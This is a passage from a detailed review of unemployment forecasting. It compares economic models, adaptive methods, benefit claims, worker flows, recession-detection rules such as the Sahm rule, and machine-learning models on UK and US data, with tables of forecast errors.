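| February | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| March | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| April | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| May | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| June | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| July | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| August | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| September | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Cardt was almost perfect in April and May, but this is little evidence that it can adapt, because unemployment had hardly moved. It did well because it did not use output. A no-change forecast would probably have done about as well in those two months, though the comparison does not include one. When unemployment started to rise in June, Cardt kept forecasting little change. From June to September it missed by 0.25 points on average, compared with 0.09 for the economic model.

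The one-month-ahead forecasts are also easier than they sound because the UK rate is a three-month average. The figure for April covers March to May, and the figure for March already includes two of those months. Forecasts three months ahead are a better test because they have no such overlap. The next table compares average forecast errors in 2020 with those in 2019, a calm year.

| Forecasts | Economic model | Cardt | Model and Cardt averaged |
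| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month ahead, 2019 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| One month ahead, 2020 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Three months ahead, 2019 | 0.081 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| Three months ahead, 2020 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

Using Cardt in normal times seems worthwhile. It increased the forecast error by 0.009 points a month in 2019 and reduced it by 0.11 points a month over nine months of 2020. At those rates, it would take about nine calm years for the added error to cancel the reduction. The result is similar for forecasts made three months ahead. But the size of the reduction depends on a policy that broke the link between output and unemployment, and there may be no such policy in a future recession.

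### Correcting the model, or averaging

The lockdown correction is a variable equal to 1 from March to May 2020 and 0 otherwise. It works like an intercept correction, except that the forecaster ties it to a known policy. Its estimated size was 0.17 points with data up to March, 0.50 with data up to April and 0.55 with data up to May, so it helped much more once the April figures were available. It could not improve the three-month-ahead forecasts until June, because those for April and May were made before the lockdown.

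This kind of adaptation is better in principle because the forecaster can remove the correction when the policy ends and keep everything else the model has learned. But the forecaster has to choose the dates well. The researchers switched the correction off after May, to match the first lockdown, but the furlough scheme continued long after that. The model was accurate in the summer without any correction, though this may be partly luck, with errors from different parts of the equation cancelling out.

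Averaging the two forecasts requires no judgement, and in 2020 the average had almost no bias because the economic model's forecasts were mostly too high and Cardt's mostly too low. The average's largest error three months ahead was 0.75 points, compared with 1.63 for the model and 0.83 for Cardt. But averaging only helps when the errors are in opposite directions. In 2019 both sets of forecasts erred in the same direction, and the average was between them.

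Castle and colleagues also use the gap between two forecasts to estimate how many jobs the furlough scheme saved. In April the economic model predicted 1.546 million unemployed for April to June, or 1.377 million with the lockdown correction. They attribute the difference of 169,000 people to furlough and related policies. This estimate is probably much too low. If even one in ten of the extra 5.5 million people away from work would otherwise have lost their jobs, the effect would be 550,000. The model was fitted to years in which output changed by a few percent, so it is a poor basis for estimating what a 28 percent fall would have done.

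### The Bank of England's projections

The Bank of England made much larger errors in the other direction. In May 2020 it published a scenario in which unemployment rose to almost 10 percent. In August it projected around 7.5 percent by the end of the year and warned of considerable uncertainty about jobs once the support schemes ended (*Bank Rate maintained at 0.1%*, 2020). In November it lowered the fourth-quarter projection to 6.3 percent, with a peak of about 7.75 percent in the second quarter of 2021 (*Monetary Policy Report*, 2020).

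The ONS first published a rate of 5.1 percent for October to December. The August projection was 2.4 percentage points too high and the November projection was 1.2 points too high. Cardt's forecast of 4.7 percent was 0.4 points too low.

The comparison gives Cardt an advantage because it used more recent data than the Bank had for either projection. Cardt used data up to August 2020, which in the study's dating means the average for July to September. Even in November, the Bank's latest figure was for June to August.

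In August, the Bank also had to estimate how many furloughed workers would lose their jobs when the furlough scheme closed, which Cardt did not account for. The government planned to close the scheme at the end of October, but on 31 October it extended the scheme, and it later extended it again. Had the scheme closed on time, unemployment might well have risen towards the Bank's figure. Cardt would not have predicted that rise, because past unemployment figures contain no information about when a subsidy will end.

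### Two years of forecasts

In *Covid-19 forecasting and implications for macroeconomic forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2022) extended the test to the end of 2021 and added a differenced version of the economic model. This time they re-estimated the coefficients as new data arrived. The table shows the RMSE in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Economic model | Differenced model | Cardt | All three averaged |
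| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Differencing made forecasts slightly better one month ahead but worse three months ahead, as one would expect if temporary shocks build up in the forecast. It removes an outdated mean, but it could not fix the main problem, which was that the model's coefficient on output no longer applied.

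The economic model made a second large error in 2021, when it again forecast a substantial rise in unemployment that did not happen. The collapse of April 2020 had dropped out of the annual comparison, so measured growth shot up. The coefficient on P two months earlier has the opposite sign and is slightly larger, so a sudden spike in growth lowers the forecast at first and then raises it.

Castle and colleagues also tested a rule for choosing between methods in advance. They treated sudden changes in their forecasts of COVID-19 cases as a warning of a break, and on that basis switched to Cardt in ten of the 24 months. The resulting forecasts had an RMSE of 0.16 one month ahead and 0.47 three months ahead, no better than using Cardt all the time. They conclude that there is little evidence that such switching helps.

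All of these results come from a very small sample. The 2020 comparison has nine forecasts one month ahead and seven three months ahead, for one country in one crisis. The researchers tested whether each method's forecasts contained information that the other's lacked. In simulations of one such case, this test detected the extra information 98 percent of the time with 100 forecasts, but only 8 percent with nine. Even so, it showed that Cardt added information to the economic model in 2020. It didn't detect any information that the model added to Cardt, but it could easily have missed it with so few forecasts, and the model's better record from June to September suggests that the model did add something. The 24 forecasts in the longer test help a little, but they cover the same pandemic and the same furlough scheme.

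### Adaptive learning for US unemployment

A much longer US sample gives adaptive methods some support, though it ends before the pandemic. In *Automatic time series modeling and forecasting*, Guerard, Thomakos and Kyriazi (2020) forecast monthly US unemployment with data from 1959 to October 2018. They re-estimate each model on a rolling window of 60 or 120 months. Their preferred method, adaptive learning, comes from *Adaptive learning forecasting, with applications in forecasting agricultural prices* (Kyriazi, Thomakos and Guerard, 2019). It combines forecasts from different models and adjusts the result using past errors, which makes it similar to the intercept correction.

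Adaptive learning had the lowest RMSE in every comparison but one, where it tied with the best single model. But its improvement over ordinary models seems to have been modest. All the models beat the no-change forecast by about 25 to 30 percent, including plain autoregressions, which the researchers describe as extremely tough to beat. The researchers also seem to have combined the two models that did best over the test period, and a forecaster could not have known in advance which two those would be.

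A 30 percent improvement is useful, but the gain is small compared with the errors at turning points. If the no-change forecast typically misses by 0.2 percentage points in a month, the improvement reduces the error to 0.14. The study gives one average for the whole period, so it does not show whether adaptive learning helped in 2008.

Adding benefit claims or an index of leading indicators clearly improved the forecasts only with the 120-month window, because a 60-month window has too little data to estimate the extra coefficients well.

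The same study shows that a search for breaks can easily find too many. When the researchers used a program to look for shifts and outliers in the unemployment rate from 1994 to 2018, it kept 47 of them, about one every six months. The model then fitted the past far better, but knowing when past breaks happened does not help to predict when the next one will come. With breaks this frequent, many are probably ordinary ups and downs that the model cannot otherwise explain.

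These methods would have needed extra care if run through 2020. A 60-month window would have kept April 2020 at full weight for five years, and in the earlier example that month alone eliminated the estimated momentum. Discounting would have made the problem worse at first because it gives the latest months the most weight, whereas other models stayed usable by giving the pandemic months less weight.

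### The same devices in the two US recessions

By a rough calculation, adaptation would have worked differently in the two US episodes. The table shows the average miss, in percentage points, of three forecasts made one period ahead: the autoregression with a fixed mean of 5.7 percent, the no-change forecast, and the differenced autoregression. The coefficient is 0.9 for quarterly data and 0.97 for monthly data.

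| Period forecast | Fixed mean | No change | Differenced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 Q3 to 2009 Q4 (quarterly) | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| April 2020 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| May 2020 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| June to August 2020 (monthly) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

In the Great Recession, differencing cut the average forecast error by more than half because unemployment kept rising for several quarters. The fixed-mean model's forecasts were too low every time. The differenced model overshot in the second and third quarters of 2009, when the rise was slowing, but by much less than the other models had undershot.

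For May 2020, the differenced model extends April's rise and forecasts an unemployment rate of 24.7 percent, but the actual rate was 13.3 percent. From June it is again the most accurate of the three models, because it extends the previous month's fall and the rate kept falling.

Cardt removes very large changes and halves trends, which helps guard against an error like the one in May. But the UK comparison did not test these safeguards on a spike in unemployment, because British unemployment did not spike. Although the comparison is good evidence that an adaptive forecast can avoid being misled by output, it is weak evidence about how Cardt would have coped with the American figures.

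A forecaster can do better than adapting at a fixed speed by asking why unemployment has jumped. In November 2008, after a banking collapse and with firms cutting jobs permanently, the rise was likely to last, so fast adaptation made sense. In early May 2020, forecasters could see that most unemployed Americans were on temporary layoff. They therefore had reason to treat much of the jump as temporary and leave their estimate of the long-run mean unchanged, even though the latest data pointed to a higher one.

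## Can earlier data warn of a turn?

The unemployment rate comes out about three weeks after the survey week, so forecasters look for data that change or are published sooner. Benefit claims and worker flows improve forecasts of unemployment for the next month or two, but help little beyond that. Rules for detecting recessions usually signal one after unemployment has started to rise, which was early enough to be useful in 2008 but too late in 2020.

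### Benefit claims

The US Department of Labor publishes each week's unemployment insurance claims on the following Thursday. The figure for the week ending 21 March 2020 came out on 26 March, six weeks before the April unemployment rate. In ordinary times, though, claims add little to forecasts based on past unemployment.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on the years 1990 to 2019. Every month they re-estimated each model on earlier data and forecast the one-month change in unemployment 1 to 12 months ahead. The table gives the forecasts' mean squared errors, in squared percentage points multiplied by 100. Every column except the last covers 2005–09.

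| Model | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 4 months ahead, 1990–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 2.35 |
| Past unemployment | 2.29 | 2.82 | 3.33 | 4.01 | 1.93 |
| Past unemployment and claims | 2.10 | 2.84 | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.95 |
| Past unemployment, claims and leading index | 1.81 | 1.91 | 3.24 | 3.81 | 2.00 |

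The no-change forecast has a mean squared error of 4.02, which stands for 0.0402 squared points, or an RMSE of 0.20 points. One month ahead, the model with claims has an error of 2.10, or an RMSE of 0.145 points. The model with only past unemployment has an error of 2.29, so about nine tenths of the improvement comes from momentum in unemployment itself. Adding claims reduced the RMSE by less than 0.01 points.

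Twelve months ahead, the model with claims was slightly worse than a forecast of no change. These errors also understate how hard it is to forecast a year ahead, because each is the error in one month's change, not in the total change up to that month. If each of the twelve monthly forecasts is 0.2 points too low, the forecast for the end of the year is 2.4 points too low. Over the full 30 years, no model's forecasts for six months or more ahead were significantly better than a forecast of no change.

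The leading index did better in 2005–09. It is the Conference Board's average of series that tend to turn before the economy does, such as factory orders, building permits, share prices and unemployment claims. Adding it cut the error of forecasts four months ahead from 2.84 to 1.91. But in 1995–99, when unemployment was falling, it raised the error from 2.22 to 2.88, and over the whole 30 years it did not reduce the error at that horizon.

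Xiao and colleagues do not say that they used real-time data. Claims are hardly revised, so this matters mainly for the leading index. The Conference Board revises that index and sometimes changes its components, so a forecaster in 2008 might have gained less from it than the table suggests.

Xiao, Chen and Guerard (2022) added the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, a popular recession indicator, in a later version of the study, *Forecasting the US Unemployment Rate*. The estimated variance of the monthly shocks stayed at 0.020, so the gap explained almost nothing beyond what claims and the leading index already explained.

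### Worker flows

Barnichon and Nekarda developed the worker-flow method in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment* (2012), and Şahin and Tasci later used it during the pandemic. In this method, the unemployment rate moves toward L = p/(p + q), where p and q are the monthly rates at which people enter and leave unemployment. L therefore gives advance notice of where the unemployment rate is heading. Americans move in and out of unemployment so quickly that the rate usually closes 90 percent of its distance to L in about four months.

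Suppose unemployment is 5.0 percent, with p at 0.030 and q at 0.570, so the steady state L is also 5.0 percent. Then layoffs raise p to 0.032 and slower hiring lowers q to 0.530. L rises to 0.032/0.562, or 5.7 percent. Unemployment closes 1 − e^−0.562, or 43 percent, of the remaining gap each month, so it reaches 5.3 percent after one month, 5.5 after two and 5.6 after three. A no-change forecast made at the start would be 5.0 percent for all three months.

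In practice the flows keep changing, so Barnichon and Nekarda forecast p and q with a VAR that includes claims and an index of job advertisements. The table compares the RMSE, in percentage points, of their forecasts with that of the professionals' forecasts for 1976–2006.

| Forecast for | Worker flows | Greenbook | SPF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current quarter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Next quarter | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
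| Two quarters ahead | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Only the advantage in the current quarter is statistically significant. SPF panellists already know the unemployment rate for the first month of the quarter when they reply, so that advantage covers about two months.

The test used real-time unemployment figures but later versions of the claims and advertising data. Revisions to monthly claims were at most about 3 percent in the years Barnichon and Nekarda could check, so using the later versions probably helped the model very little. When they left out both series to get a true real-time test, the model's RMSE was still almost 20 percent below the Greenbook's for the current quarter, but no lower for the next quarter.

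The model did less well from 2007 to 2012, a period that included the Great Recession, when forecasts were most needed. Its RMSE for the current quarter was 0.16, slightly lower than the SPF's 0.17, but its RMSE a year ahead was 1.94, higher than the SPF's 1.58. A version that also tracks people joining and leaving the labour force had a lower RMSE for the current quarter (0.13) but an even higher one a year ahead (2.11).

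The method may be more useful combined with other forecasts than in place of them. Averaging it with the SPF and a simple time-series model, using weights estimated from past errors, gave forecasts for 1976–2006 with about 35 percent less error than the SPF alone for the current quarter and 15 percent less for the next. *Forecasting unemployment across countries* (Barnichon and Garda, 2016) also reports substantial improvements in other advanced economies with very different labour markets. Where people change jobs less often, unemployment takes longer to reach L, so today's flows could help predict unemployment further ahead.

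### Forecasting claims in March 2020

During the pandemic, even unemployment insurance claims came too late to warn of the turn, so economists tried to forecast the claims. *Nowcasting unemployment insurance claims in the time of COVID-19* (Larson and Sinclair, 2021) used the dates on which states declared an emergency. Washington declared one on 29 February 2020 and West Virginia, the last state, on 16 March. Because the dates differed, economists could use what happened in the early states to predict what was about to happen in the others.

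They divided each state's claims by its mid-February claims and estimated how that ratio depended on the number of weeks since the state's declaration. If claims in the states that declared early were, say, 15 times their mid-February level after three weeks, the model would predict about the same ratio for a state just reaching its third week. They then added up the states' predicted claims and scaled the total by the model's latest percentage error, which works much like an intercept correction.

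Every Thursday from 12 March they forecast the claims for the week in progress, which the government would publish a week later. They compared this model with autoregressions on the past three weeks of claims and with models that used Google searches for the word "unemployment".

All of the models missed by 76 to 92 percent for the week ending 21 March, when claims rose more than tenfold. A week later, the model with state-level Google searches was best, missing by 10 percent, and the declarations model came second. For the week ending 4 April, when claims peaked at 6.2 million (before seasonal adjustment), the declarations model missed by only 4 percent, or about 250,000 claims, while the other models missed by 1 million to more than 3 million.

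The advantage was gone by late April. From then on, the autoregressions missed by 1 to 6 percent and the declarations model by around 10 to 15 percent. Over all ten weeks, the declarations model was significantly more accurate than the Google models, but not significantly more accurate than the autoregressions. Larson and Sinclair also tried several other models on the same ten weeks, so the best model was picked partly with hindsight.

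Social media might have given a signal in the week that all these models missed. *Can social media reliably estimate unemployment?* tests JoblessBERT, a language model that estimates claims from people's posts. For the week ending 21 March, the model estimated 2.66 million claims two days before the week was over. The actual number was 2.9 million, and a forecast based on the industry consensus was 327,200. The model's estimate would have been available a week before the official figure. But one success in a retrospective test is little evidence of how often such a model would give false alarms, and in 2020 a good forecast of claims did not guarantee a good forecast of unemployment.

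### Detecting a recession from unemployment

The best-known rule for detecting a recession is the one that Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019. Take the average unemployment rate over the latest three months:

A(t) = [u(t) + u(t−1) + u(t−2)] / 3

The rule signals a recession when A(t) is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest value in the past 12 months. Averaging prevents one noisy month from triggering the signal.

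On current data, the average was lowest in May 2007, at 4.43 percent. By February 2008 it was

(5.0 + 5.0 + 4.9)/3 = 4.97 percent

which is 0.53 points higher, so the rule gave a signal. The BLS published the February figures in early March. The rates it first published for January and February were each 0.1 points lower, however, so in real time the signal would have come a month or two later.

In March 2020 the average was only 0.27 points above its low of 3.57 percent. In April it was

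(3.5 + 4.4 + 14.8)/3 = 7.57 percent

or 4.0 points above. The April figures came out on 8 May, when unemployment had already peaked and the recession was officially over. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, date this signal to March, but only because they assign each signal to whichever month's reading is closer to the threshold.

Michaillat and Saez try to detect recessions sooner by adding job vacancies, which fall when a recession begins. They calculate how far the three-month average of the vacancy rate has dropped below its highest value in the past 12 months. Their indicator is the smaller of that drop and the rise in unemployment, so it rises only when vacancies have fallen and unemployment has risen. This removes many of the blips in each series, which lets them lower the threshold to 0.3 points. For recessions since 1960, their rule gives a signal 0.8 months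 after the start on average, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. In 2008 it was two months slower, because vacancies took longer to fall.

Neither rule gave a false alarm between 1960 and 2022, but each threshold is the lowest value that produces none in those years, so this record is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. Outside recessions, the unemployment indicator reached 0.5 points in June 2003, 0.6 in 1959 and 4 in 1934.

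The Sahm rule's 0.5-point threshold also suits the United States better than Japan. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) finds that the rule detected only 4 of Japan's 11 recessions. Japanese unemployment responds weakly to output. With Ball and colleagues' coefficient of 0.17 for Japan, a 0.5-point rise in unemployment would take an output shortfall of about 3 percent, while 1 percent is enough in the United States.

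### A test without hindsight

A fairer test would choose the rule before each recession. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2026) simulates this for every recession since 1978. Its algorithm builds 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining unemployment and vacancies in different ways. It keeps those that would have detected every earlier recession without a false alarm, then chooses among them based on their performance on past episodes set aside for testing. An indicator gives a first warning when it crosses its lower threshold, and the estimated probability of recession reaches 100 percent at its upper threshold.

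On average, the first warning came 1.2 months after a recession started, certainty came after 4.8 months, and the NBER's announcement came after 6.3 months. The next table uses current data to show how much of the rise in unemployment was still to come at each signal in 2008.

| Signal | Available | Latest unemployment rate (%) | Rise still to come (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sahm rule | March 2008 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
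| Michaillat, first warning | May 2008 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Michaillat, certainty | September 2008 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| NBER announcement | December 2008 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

In the Great Recession, the signal came after the recession had started but before most of the rise in unemployment. In 2020, the first warning used April data and the signal became certain with May data, but unemployment rose no further after April.

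Michaillat also finds that speed is a poor reason to choose a rule. The study compares 34 ways of picking indicators, and the seven based only on how early the first warning came did worst. The most extreme of these put the probability of a recession close to 100% throughout 2023 and 2024, but none occurred.

### The 2024 signal

The Sahm rule crossed its threshold in July 2024, at 0.53 points. With unrounded unemployment rates the reading was 0.49, and it crossed a month later. Michaillat and Saez's indicator had crossed 0.3 in the spring and stood at 0.54 in August. They turned this into a probability by assuming that the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8, the highest threshold that would have caught every recession since 1960:

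(0.54 − 0.3)/(0.8 − 0.3) = 48 percent

Also counting the recessions from 1929 to 1959 lowered the upper limit to 0.6 and raised the probability to 80 percent. Michaillat's simulated algorithm reached 100 percent in July.

The NBER never declared a recession. Adding vacancies did not prevent the false alarm, perhaps because vacancies were falling from an exceptional post-pandemic high. Michaillat has since retrained the algorithm on data that include the episode. It now puts the probability of a recession in 2024 at zero, but only because the lower threshold of the chosen indicator rose from 0.35 to 0.47 points, just enough to exclude the episode. The probability for August 2026 is also zero.

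The 2024 alarm was not entirely false as a signal about unemployment. The rate rose from 3.4 percent in April 2023 to 4.2 percent in August 2024 and 4.6 percent in November 2025. This 1.2-point rise was sustained but slow, and two thirds of it happened before the signal.

The unemployment rate was down to 4.0 percent by November 2026 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), but the labour force had shrunk by 1 million people in a year. If all of them had stayed and counted as unemployed, the rate would still be about 4.6 percent. That is an upper limit, since many may have retired or left the country. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). A rule based only on rises in the unemployment rate cannot detect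 this kind of weakness.

### Was the Great Recession predictable?

Recession-probability models try to give a warning in advance. Chung (2023), in *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession*, concludes that the first was "largely predictable in real time" and the second not at all. The study uses 25 economic and financial series, as they stood each month from November 2006, to estimate the probability P of a recession up to a year ahead:

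ln[P/(1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁·x₁ + … + b₂₅·x₂₅

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps P between 0 and 1. The best version shrinks the coefficients towards zero, because a model with 25 predictors can easily overfit a handful of recessions. The most important predictor is the term spread, here the interest rate on five-year government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills. It tends to turn negative when investors expect the central bank to cut rates.

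The models available at the time did much worse. According to Michaillat, who draws on a 2011 review by James Hamilton, one based on the term spread gave a 50 percent probability of recession in April 2007. By 20 August 2008, eight months into the recession, the probability had fallen to 0.1 percent. Two others, which estimate when the economy switches between growth and recession, did not signal a recession until January 2009, a month after the NBER's announcement.

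Chung used real-time data but chose the predictors and methods some 15 years later, with the help of research published since the crisis. That hindsight is a considerable advantage.

Chung's probabilities also overstate the chance of a recession. Expansions last about six times as long as recessions, so the study gives each recession month more weight to make the two groups count equally. This multiplies the estimated odds of a recession by roughly six, so a reading of 50 percent corresponds to true odds of about one to six, or a 14 percent chance. The weighting is reasonable if the model is used as an alarm rather than to forecast exact probabilities.

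In early 2008 the forecasters, too, thought a recession was about as likely as not, and then changed their minds. A model that kept signaling a recession through the summer of 2008 would have been a real improvement, but it would not have shown that unemployment would reach 10 percent.

Chung's negative result for 2020 is easier to accept, since nobody could have predicted a virus from any series on the list. The term spread was negative before that recession too, but this looks like a coincidence. Rules based on the spread signaled another recession in 2023–24, but none followed. Of the last three warnings, only the one before the Great Recession was clearly correct and not a coincidence.

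### How much warning, and how often wrong?

The detection rules take about a month longer than their average delays, because each month's data come out at the start of the next month. The table accounts for this extra month.

| Source | Warning | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit claims | One to two months ahead | No yes-or-no signal |
| Worker flows | About two months ahead | No yes-or-no signal |
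| State emergency declarations | One week ahead, from the third week of the crisis | Tested in one crisis only |
| Sahm rule | About three months after a recession starts | 1 of 10 signals since 1960 |
| Michaillat's algorithm, first warning | About two months after a recession starts | 1 of 7 signals since 1978 |
| Term spread | Up to a year ahead | At least one, in 2023–24 |

The false-alarm rates are very uncertain. Even if a third of the signals from Michaillat's algorithm were false in the long run, a set of seven would have a 26 percent chance of including at most one false alarm. The Sahm rule's rate is also biased downward, since nine of its ten signals come from the years used to set the threshold.

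Even so, a signal with a one-in-three chance of being wrong would have been worth acting on in the spring of 2008. A forecaster who trusted it and assumed an average post-war rise in unemployment would have forecast 7.6 percent for the end of 2009. Giving that forecast a two-thirds weight and an unchanged rate of 5.0 percent a one-third weight produces an average of 6.7 percent. That would have been 3.2 points too low, whereas the New York Fed staff's forecast that April was 4.4 points too low.

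## Do nonlinear and machine-learning models do better?

When forecasting US unemployment a quarter ahead, one machine-learning model had a typical error a third smaller than an autoregression's in 2007–2019, but 39 percent larger in 2022–2025. Other nonlinear models have a similarly uneven record. A few unusual months can also decide which model comes first, so the rankings are less reliable than they look.

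### Separate coefficients for rising unemployment

Unemployment rises faster than it falls, so economists have long tried models with more than one set of coefficients. The simplest is the threshold autoregression (TAR), which switches between two sets when a chosen series crosses a fixed value. In *Inference in TAR Models*, Hansen found statistically significant threshold effects in the US unemployment rate.

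The version that Xiao and colleagues fitted to 1959–2019 data predicts next month's change in unemployment from the last six monthly changes. It uses one set of weights if the third most recent change was 0.1 percentage points or less, which was true 78 percent of the time, and another if it was larger.

| Monthly change | Weight in quiet periods | Weight after a sharp rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest | −0.07 | 0.17 |
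| 2nd latest | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3rd latest | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 4th latest | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5th latest | 0.13 | −0.09 |
| 6th latest | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The six weights add up to similar totals after a sharp rise and in quiet periods, but they are distributed differently. After a sharp rise, the latest three changes have a combined weight of 0.52, and the weights on the earlier three cancel out. In quiet periods, the latest three have a combined weight of only 0.25. The model therefore responds about twice as strongly to a rise that has just begun.

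The two sets of weights give similar forecasts in practice. Unemployment changed by −0.1, 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 points in the six months to July 2008. For August, the weights for a sharp rise give a forecast of +0.12 points and the quiet weights give +0.08, but the actual rise was 0.3. The model also switches late, because it uses the weights for a sharp rise only when the third-latest change is large. Over the whole period, the threshold model fitted the data slightly worse than a linear model with seasonal terms.

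The best-known results for nonlinear models come from a comparison that Montgomery, Zarnowitz, Tsay and Tiao published in 1998, using data up to 1993. According to Xiao and colleagues, nonlinear models in that comparison cut forecast errors by as much as 28 percent and helped most when the economy was contracting and unemployment was rising. In that best case, more than half of the improvement came in the first quarter of the forecast.

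Early successes depended partly on choices that had little to do with recessions. Rothman found that his rankings were sensitive to whether he first removed long swings from the unemployment rate. *Superior Forecasts of the U.S. Unemployment Rate Using a Nonparametric Method* soon followed the threshold model, reporting that a competing method with no fixed equation outperformed traditional time-series models on the same data. When researchers keep trying new methods on the same few recessions, some will do well by luck.

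### Why trees cannot forecast a record

Many machine-learning forecasts come from regression trees. A tree divides past months into groups using a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether benefit claims rose last month and whether share prices fell. To forecast, it finds the group that matches current conditions and takes the average of what happened next:

F = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

where y₁ to yₙ are the outcomes in that group. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, each grown on a different random part of the data. Boosting adds small trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left.

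A tree forecasts unemployment by averaging the rates in a group of past months, so its forecast cannot exceed the highest rate in its data. Before 2020, the highest US rate since 1948 was 10.8 percent, in late 1982. A tree fitted to the level of unemployment therefore could not have forecast the 14.8 percent of April 2020. If each group had to contain at least five months, its highest possible forecast would have been 10.6 percent, the average of the five highest months.

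A forecaster can partly avoid this limit by having the tree predict the change in unemployment and adding that change to the latest rate. The largest monthly rise before 2020 was 1.3 points, in October 1949, so the highest possible forecast for April 2020 would have been 5.7 percent (4.4 + 1.3). That is even further from the actual rate, but over several months the forecasts could climb past the old record.

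Whether a model predicts levels or changes matters a great deal for series that trend. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, tested several methods on 59 monthly series, mostly economic and financial. One month ahead, a random forest fitted to levels typically had an RMSE 31 percent above that of a no-change forecast. When the random forest predicted changes instead, its RMSE was typically 12 percent below that of the no-change forecast.

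Another solution, the macroeconomic random forest, fits a small linear regression in each group instead of taking an average. The regression can predict values outside the range of the data, while the tree determines which coefficients apply.

### British forecasts in 2020

Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, tested these methods on Britain. They combined 112 monthly UK series with 19 from the United States and re-estimated every model each month from January 2008. The table shows each model's RMSE for unemployment as a ratio to an autoregression's, calculated from the paper's mean squared errors. A number below 1 means the model beat the autoregression. Lasso and ridge are linear regressions that shrink the coefficients of many predictors towards zero. "Averages" means the model was also given moving averages of each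 series.

| Model | 1 month ahead, 2008–2019 | 1 month ahead, 2008–Sept 2020 | 3 months ahead, 2008–2019 | 3 months ahead, 2008–Sept 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Lasso (linear) | 0.94 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Ridge with averages (linear) | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| Random forest with averages | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Macroeconomic random forest, past unemployment only in its regressions | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

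Up to 2019, ridge regression was the best model in the table at both horizons. With nine more months of data, its 25 percent advantage at the three-month horizon became a 21 percent disadvantage. The random forest's results hardly changed, and it ranked first.

The linear models failed because they projected the collapse in output and other series onto the job market. The best employment model for 2008–2019 was also a ridge regression, and in 2020 it forecast a collapse that didn't happen. As with Castle and colleagues' economic model, the forecast was wrong because furlough kept jobs from falling with output.

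The random forest probably succeeded partly because it cannot forecast extremes. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that this limit can protect a forecaster from implausible predictions. British unemployment barely moved in the spring of 2020, so a method that could not forecast a large jump had an advantage.

The results were the opposite for total hours worked, which did collapse. Only the macroeconomic random forests beat the autoregression one month ahead, with RMSEs 11 to 16 percent lower over 2008–2020. Ordinary forests could not forecast a fall of that size. Neural networks can in principle forecast record values, but they failed too, perhaps because they had no explicit linear part. US unemployment in 2020 behaved much more like British hours than like British unemployment, so the ordinary forest's good result for British unemployment is weak evidence that it would forecast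 US unemployment well.

### A boosting model before and after the pandemic

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) starts from the observation that a plain autoregression often forecasts better than a random forest trained on hundreds of series. Trees need many splits to approximate a straight line, and a few hundred quarters of data are too few to support enough splits to do it well.

LGB+ lets boosting use straight lines as well as trees. It starts from the average outcome and improves the forecast in small steps:

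new F = old F + η × (small tree or one-variable regression)

Here η (eta) is a small fraction that limits how much each step changes the forecast. At each step the algorithm fits a tree and a regression to the current errors in a random sample of quarters. It then keeps whichever better predicts the quarters left out of that sample.

The test used a standard database of US quarterly series beginning in 1961, with the models re-estimated every two years. The table shows each method's RMSE for unemployment divided by that of an autoregression. TabPFN is a pretrained model, discussed below.

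| Method | 2007–2019: 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 2022–early 2025: 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LGB+ | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.39 | 1.69 | 1.56 |
| Boosting with trees only | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.51 | 2.91 | 1.46 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.45 |
| Ridge regression (linear) | 1.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
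| TabPFN | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 1.08 |
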